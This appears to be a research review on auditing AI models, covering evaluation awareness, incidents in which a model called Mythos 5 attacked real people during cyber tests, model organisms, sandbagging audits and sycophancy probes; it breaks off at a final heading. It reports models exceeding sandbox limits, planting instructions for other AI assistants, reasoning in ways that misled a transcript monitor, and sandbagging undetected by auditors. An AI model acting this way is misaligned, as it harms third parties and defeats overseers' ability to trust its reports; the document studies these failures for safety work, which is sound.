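Written reasoning is also an uncertain measure of awareness. When the researchers stopped Mythos 5 and asked what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. Either the model often recognises the test without writing that down, or the question leads it to a conclusion it had not reached before. Asking more questions won't settle this, since each could have the same effect. Probing the model's internal state during the run, before anyone asks, could help.

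Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They find a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness, either from the difference between test-like and realistic prompts or from sparse autoencoder features. They then steer the model away from that direction and see whether it misbehaves more often in the same test. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In some tests the model misbehaved more often with the representations suppressed, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on them.

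Subtracting the awareness direction may change other things too. A comparison with random directions wouldn't rule this out, as the steering experiments on Qwen showed. Prompts that look like tests often contain a moral dilemma, so the awareness direction may also represent that something is ethically wrong. Removing that could make the model behave carelessly whether or not it had represented the prompt as a test. Subtracting directions for related concepts, such as danger or fiction, would be a stricter comparison.

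A model's suspicion that its situation isn't real can make bad conduct more or less likely. The model may take a fake setting as permission, since nobody can get hurt, or as a warning, since somebody is probably grading it. In AISI's exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Suspecting an alignment test, by contrast, generally led models not to attack. A direction built from test-like prompts could carry both ideas. Suppressing it might raise or lower the rate of bad conduct, depending on which idea had more influence, and no change might mean that the two effects cancelled out.

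Even a clean increase could mean either that the model is behaving strategically for its graders or that the test reminds it of rules it learned in training. Both would make its behavior in a test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, but only strategic behavior would involve anything like deceit.

### Attacks on real people

AISI's exercises followed a real incident in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge. In this kind of challenge, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's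 software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

The model's reasoning referred to these people as "personas" who were part of the exercise. In August, AISI told reporters that it didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

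Anthropic had meanwhile found similar incidents in its own tests and examined them in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). According to the prompts, the test environment had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

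In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that description and wrote that it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, it should have stopped once it had better evidence. It might instead have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue (AISI calls this motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning). It might have been reckless, willing to continue even if the harm could be real. Or it might have known its targets were real but written otherwise.

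### What the reruns showed

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue in a simulated environment, and in others they asked it about the situation.

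After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake doesn't explain this well, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the same text that had failed to stop it. Still, it may never have drawn that conclusion while attacking, because nobody asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The 22 runs in which the model stopped also show that a prohibition could stop it when the facts had not.

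The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise must have a solution and so this target must be part of it. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but we would expect mistakes to favour that conclusion because the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did with the same evidence, which is more informative than the direction of the mistakes.

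Anthropic's comparison for the PyPI incident has a similar weakness. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the run separately, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. But the copies had been asked to make that judgment, and they hadn't read the prompt that falsely said there was no internet access. That prompt gave the original model some reason to doubt what it saw.

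Rerunning the original avoids this problem. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, Anthropic inserted stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the sandbox, its permitted environment, about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. When one line of output made it unambiguous that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

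That pattern suggests recklessness more than a lack of concern for real people, because the model stopped when it was certain of harm but not when harm was a serious possibility. In the reruns, Anthropic also inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Both sets of reruns started from transcripts in which the model had already gone off course, so much of what looks like a disposition to attack may be a disposition to continue whatever is already under way.

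Claude Opus 4.7 shows how the same method can separate two kinds of confusion. In another of Anthropic's tests, it attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. Anthropic tried three edits:

| Added to the transcript | Runs that engaged the real company's system |
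|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read data. This model's behavior depended on whether it had permission, and telling it that the company was real made almost no difference.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, began attacking strangers' systems after its assigned target went offline. When Anthropic added instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone. As in the shutdown study, removing the pressure to finish stopped the behaviour, at least at that point in the run. In reruns that began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

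### What the activations added

Reruns show which information changes a model's conduct, but not whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as real while writing that they were simulated, since a model that deceives and a model that deceives itself might respond to every edit in the same way. Anthropic used two tools to investigate this. The template lens measures how closely an internal state resembles the average state that precedes a given word. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a paragraph describing an internal state.

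With the template lens, states resembling those before words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The sentences contained no such words. NLA descriptions gave similar evidence. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, an NLA description described it as real.

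Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and that seems right. The difference between 8.2% and 11.6% is small. The 19% has no control rate, so we can't tell how often an NLA would describe things as real anyway. "Real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked properly. Anthropic also warns that NLA descriptions can be made up.

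The tools also found a stable signal of what Anthropic took to be rationalisation in 4% (103 of 2,430) of the answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. The NLA descriptions included "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes an innocent explanation, that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the NLA may simply have described the text.

When asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, the internal research model said no in 225 answers, but carried on with the task in 210 of them. Ten of the 210 had the rationalisation signal, while Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If the answers where it stopped were the other 15, this comparison is weak evidence, because at a rate of 10 in 210 we would expect fewer than one signal in 15 answers.

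Both tools only read the model's states. If Mythos 5 did represent its targets as real, the next step would be to strengthen that representation and see whether the attack stopped, as in the steering experiments. A hidden doubt that had no influence on the model's actions would be evidence about its honesty but wouldn't explain the attack.

Anthropic accordingly trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less certain about reruns and internal tools. Trusting the reasoning and answers most is debatable, since Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic in July. Its answers were also unreliable. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite an admitted risk, it withdrew the admission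 56% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief. On a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's, believing that the maintainer is real involves both saying so when asked and acting accordingly. Mythos 5 said the maintainer was real when asked, but did not act accordingly. It may therefore have only partly believed it, in which case there is no hidden answer for a better tool to find.

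It is also unclear what in training caused the biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. This fall counts against the simplest version of that explanation, which predicts a rise, although the mild forms may have little to do with the severe one.

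The best lead came from comparing Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midpoint on a broader set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had dropped some of these exercises from Mythos 5's training. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This shows that such training weakens the disposition, but it doesn't identify what in the weights produces it. Anthropic reports no single root cause.

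### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

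Lindsey gives the incidents as one reason. Investigating them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which he considers a natural question for interpretability. Another reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

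This suggests that developers will need internal evidence, but the September assessment shows that the tools were still far from supplying it. The assessment also shows that written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as omit information. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

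## How do the methods fare on models with known dispositions?

Anthropic could not check its internal readings of Mythos 5 against a known answer, because nobody knows for certain what dispositions that model has or what produces them. The same is true of any model that acquired its dispositions in ordinary training. If a researcher reports that one attention head makes a model agree about Sydney, others can repeat the experiments, but they can't look up whether the head is responsible.

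Some researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular disposition, so that they know the answer. In a blind audit, one group trains the model and another investigates it without knowing what the training was for.

An auditor can succeed by detecting that a model has some hidden disposition, naming the disposition, or locating its mechanism. A tool may be good for one of these and useless for the others. For example, an auditor might learn from conversations alone that a model defers to mistaken users and still know nothing about how it does so. Model organisms also let us check detection and naming more reliably than location, because the people who trained the model know what they trained it to do but usually not how its weights do it.

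### Naming a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the automated grader used in training, even if that meant exploiting the grader's flaws. The researchers trained the model partly on documents describing this behaviour, then trained it further to conceal the behaviour. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

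The three successes out of four don't measure how much sparse autoencoders helped, because they were only one of several techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting an autoencoder's active features. Some of the other techniques involved only prompting, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A team that could search the training documents could also have found the objective without examining any activations.

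AuditBench comes closer to measuring this, because the same auditor investigates the same models with one extra tool at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. One behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong, is close to the Sydney case. Four models have each behaviour, because the researchers combined two ways of training it in (on documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

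The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates the target and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the target's activations at all. They had a helper model write many varied prompts, which the target then had to continue in some unusual way:

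| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools helped with one of the four kinds of model, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty made auditing worse overall because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they weren't disposed to, and the auditor followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

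The methods did help in particular cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the auditor named the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI policy. The features therefore contained relevant information, but the auditor was more reliable with either of two prompting tools, naming the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

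In another case, the auditor failed even though the features were informative. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as auditors become more capable. Results from Haiku 4.5 may therefore understate how much the internal tools could help a better auditor.

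The auditor named the deferential models' disposition in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations. It makes sense that chat alone often missed a tendency that appears only when a user asserts something false. But the summaries made the auditor slightly worse overall, because it relied on them too much and explored less.

### Distinguishing sandbagging from weakness

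Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an auditor is always right to suspect one. A developer auditing a new model can't assume that. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also included harmless models. A sandbagging model, which does worse on a test than it can, may look just like a weak one. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models sandbagged, using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception.

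The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models of sandbagging and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for deployment. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

The probes did somewhat better than the team. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. An auditor who doesn't know which models are sandbagging has no easy way to tell a good probe from a bad one. After the game, when everyone knew which ones were, the researchers got promising results from sparse autoencoders and other probes, but they don't consider this strong evidence that the blue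 team could have won.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only needs to know how capable a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

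The game involved one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, too few to estimate how often such methods fail. But it does show that a competent team can spend several weeks' worth of working hours and still do no better than guessing.

### When the model won't explain itself

An internal tool can also seem useful when the auditor could have just asked the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car and use one to four of them to decide whether to buy it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation that cites other facts, and some to give no explanation.

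The auditor, again a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent:

| Extra help | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

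When the model was truthful, asking it worked best. When it was silent or misleading, relevance patching (a gradient method related to attribution patching) added about four points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added almost nothing.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues compared the score each tool gave a fact with whether the model's rule used that fact. Whether the rule used a fact explained over half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores from the autoencoder and from another tool that reads words off internal states. Those two tools mostly picked up that the prompt mentioned a car's colour or price, which is obvious from reading it. In the Sydney case, a feature for "the user has an opinion" could likewise be active in a model that ignores the opinion.

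Relevance patching helped most with finding which facts mattered. For models that gave no explanation, the auditor scored 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% without it, on a measure that rewards naming relevant facts and penalises naming irrelevant ones. Finding these facts is closer to finding a disposition's trigger than its mechanism, but this is still the clearest case here of an internal tool adding information that ten examples of behaviour did not provide.

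### Circuits that someone put there

To test whether a method locates the right mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers of this kind. For each one, it assigns the steps of a chosen algorithm to particular components, then trains the network so that interchange interventions on those components have the effects the algorithm predicts. It argues that methods that fail on these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

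Current methods find much of these circuits, and their mistakes are mostly omissions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on 16 InterpBench cases. Between 72% and 81% of their errors were missed connections, and the rest were wrongly included ones. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates each connection's effect by moving between two inputs in several small steps instead of a single step, missed an average of 1.65 connections per case. For someone who wants to remove a disposition, missing a connection is the worse mistake, because that connection may be part of another route to the behaviour.

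Larger models rarely come with a known circuit, so researchers score methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, does this for four language models on tasks such as arithmetic and completing "John gave a drink to". It also includes one model with a built-in circuit for the naming task. In the table, the first score is the average faithfulness gap between circuits of various sizes and the full GPT-2 small, so lower is better. The second is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one in the model with the built-in circuit, so higher is better:

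| Method | Gap from GPT-2 small | True connection ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, stepping between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Attribution patching with average values was nearly the best on the known circuit, despite mediocre results on GPT-2. Part of the explanation may be that Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it can miss interactions because it tests connections one at a time. One built-in circuit is limited evidence, but it suggests that a method can do very well on faithfulness without finding the right connections.

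*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing circuits of equal size proposed by the same method. On InterpBench, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 2.5% to 16.2% of comparisons, depending on the method. This error rate depended even more on how researchers replaced the removed components. For one method, it was 8.4% when they used values from other inputs and 51.9%, slightly worse than chance, when they used zeros.

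Scores on MIB have continued to rise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which entrants improved on some of the best faithfulness scores by combining several methods or dropping connections whose effects were inconsistent. However, it gives no scores for the new entries on the model with the built-in circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents a method that looks for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, it reports an average gap from the full model of about 0.24, against 0.92 for a recent competing method, but this is also a faithfulness score.

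MIB's other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. The competition entries then beat DAS by using non-linear maps. That gain is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match a variable to a network that doesn't use it.

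### Are planted dispositions easier to find?

Model organisms are useful only if methods that work on them also work on dispositions that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a disposition by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces that ordinary training does not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports traces of finetuning in 33 model organisms. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their internal states over the first few words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, that difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". An auditor with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best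 auditor without access did so for 39%, even though it could send the models ten times as many prompts.

The marks seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can improve its predictions by representing finance all the time. When the researchers removed the difference, the models they tested got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting other text. So the auditor had found a trace of the training material, which may not be what makes the model give bad advice. The broader kind of training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

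To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method built the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of the original model's training. Quirks trained this way were usually among the hardest to identify, and those learned by imitating another model's answers were also hard to identify. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, 16.3% in the imitators, and 10.8% in models trained by the most realistic method.

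Two models can behave alike and differ greatly in how easily a tool can read them. That supports the objection, but no single remedy has worked reliably. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data nearly removed the marks. When Szablewski and colleagues did this, the same tool's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were much simpler than deception.

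Planting a disposition can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, so an auditor may be studying a broken model. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, a simple tool that translates internal states into words tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

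The pattern was less consistent in 163 models trained to make biased medical decisions. Among models biased by a patient's race, a similar tool revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models biased by gender, it revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more conversational ability. These are only correlations. Scaling the trained change in the weights back to about 80% of its size seemed to work as a repair. In the reported example, the model recovered some of its medical accuracy and the bias stayed as frequent as before.

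Deliberate concealment has an effect in the same direction as damage. Taylor and colleagues, whose red team could train its models directly to sandbag, note that sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to catch. For instance, a model that decides to sandbag by reasoning about it may write that reasoning down.

The tools may therefore do better or worse on real models than on model organisms. In practice, it may matter more that most of Szablewski and colleagues' best results came from comparing a model with a version from before it acquired the quirk. A developer can also compare a new model with an earlier version, but the difference will include everything else the model learned in between.

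## Do mechanisms found on some inputs predict behaviour on others?

Suppose researchers correctly locate the mechanism that makes a model agree about Sydney. They have located it on the prompts they used, but the disposition covers every conversation in which a user is mistaken, including conversations that nobody has had yet. Predicting those takes three steps:

1. On the tested prompts, the mechanism leads from the trigger to the behaviour.
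2. A new prompt with the same trigger engages the same mechanism.
3. Nothing about the new prompt masks the mechanism or brings in a different one.

Patching and ablation support the first step. Researchers often assume the other two, although they can partly check them by testing a circuit or direction on prompts that weren't used to find it.

### Circuits on altered prompts

The GPT-2 small circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" relies on spotting the repeated name, and the model makes more errors when the story repeats "Mary" as well. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added one or two extra mentions of "Mary" and measured the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

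| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Two extra | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The extra mentions greatly lowered the model's confidence in the right name, but the circuit's confidence stayed high. This difference arose because the test ablated every path outside the circuit. Only the second "John" could then reach the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit had to suppress "John". In the whole model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

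When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads and most of the same connections (92% with one extra "Mary" and 85% with two). The second step therefore largely held, but the circuit still gave the wrong prediction. Prompts that repeat only one name can't show what these heads do when two names are repeated.

Other altered prompts seem to engage different mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 when a circuit matches the whole model and 0 when it does no better than having no circuit.

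Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of task variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. They counted any shortfall larger than the measurement noise as a failure, so many of these failures may be mild, but some were large. One task lists objects and boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But every circuit for completing a repeated sequence worked on the other variants of that task.

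Finding one circuit for all the prompts pooled together doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with arithmetic and got a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the arithmetic. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The pooled circuit had combined parts of both. A faithful "sycophancy circuit" found on a mixture of geography and poetry prompts could likewise contain two mechanisms, and the model might use neither on legal questions. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding one circuit per group.

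*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt in the "Mary" task, and these circuits cluster by sentence format. In one set of comparisons in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, when the worse of two circuits had the better faithfulness score, choosing it on that basis lowered performance on held-out inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

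### What triggers deference?

The trigger for a behaviour may also be narrower or broader than researchers suppose. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model gave in to mistaken users 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it called for an expert. Steering along a direction found on the casual prompts also made the model less willing to agree with users who were right about hard facts, by 3% under the casual framing and 30% under the neutral one. A developer who tested the fix only on casual prompts would have missed most of this side effect.

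How well a result generalises to other inputs can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, a steering vector made for either kind worked about as well on the other kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by 19.

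*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), the study closest to the Sydney case, found a broader trigger than the label "sycophancy" suggests. It gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

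Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to users is one case of a general and mostly useful tendency to update on information in the prompt. To test this, they found a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, including on prompts they hadn't used to choose the weights, and the models' other abilities stayed largely intact. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the researchers hadn't used such corrections to choose the weights.

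Here a mechanism found on one kind of input helped predict behaviour on another. It also suggests a risk in removing the disposition. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, since it adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time against Sonnet's 78%. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, including cases where it was correct, the rates were 27% and 98%, so some of Opus's apparent resistance to flattery may be a general reluctance to accept suggestions.

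### Probes that miss sycophantic lies

A developer might hope to catch false agreement with a probe for lying. Researchers usually evaluate such probes by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher lie score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The probe in *Rift* (2026) scored perfectly when transferred between lies about geography, science and history. However, the lies on all three topics followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognise, so the score is weak evidence that it would detect lies in other formats.

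Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied more than the topic. In Llama-3.3-70B, they trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe worked well on the other four kinds. They then asked the model science questions twice, the second time with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies.

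Ying and colleagues explain which probes transfer by comparing their directions. An ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, but a model's states vary along only a small fraction of them. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the states in the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the states vary only in the first coordinate, probes with these directions rank every state identically, and their weighted similarity is 1. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But computing it requires training a second probe on the new kind of data, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

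Later training also changed the result. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the same model and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe validated early in training may therefore work less well on the finished model.

The probe's scores might be low because there is no lie to detect. If Shapira and colleagues are right that the model updates on what the user says, it may represent its new answer as true. Ying and colleagues' data don't exclude this.

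### Checking the mechanism on each new input

The most encouraging results come from a method that tests the second step instead of assuming it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly after they changed a task. For the "Mary" task, the relevant variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the story. They used DAS to find where the model stores this variable on familiar prompts. They then took the variable's value from a new prompt and patched it into several familiar prompts that the model gets right. If the model then gave the name that the new value calls for, they predicted that it would answer the new prompt correctly.

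They compared their method with simpler predictors, such as the model's confidence in its answer and probes trained on other internal states. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.997, while the best confidence score reached 0.767. When they changed the currency in a task about prices, their method reached 0.856 and the best confidence score 0.631. Their method was the best on 8 of 10 altered tasks. On unaltered exam questions from many subjects, it did no better than confidence, probably because such questions have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format.

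Huang and colleagues assume that a model that consistently answers well has a systematic solution and will keep using it. Their method would have wrongly predicted errors if the model had often reached right answers in another way, so its success suggests that this was rare on these tasks. Because the method needs the new prompt to make a prediction, a developer could use something similar to monitor a deployed model for deference, but not to forecast how it will treat users whose messages nobody has seen. The study also covers only tasks with right answers, and a disposition such as deference may be less systematic.

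### What the experiments would have to vary

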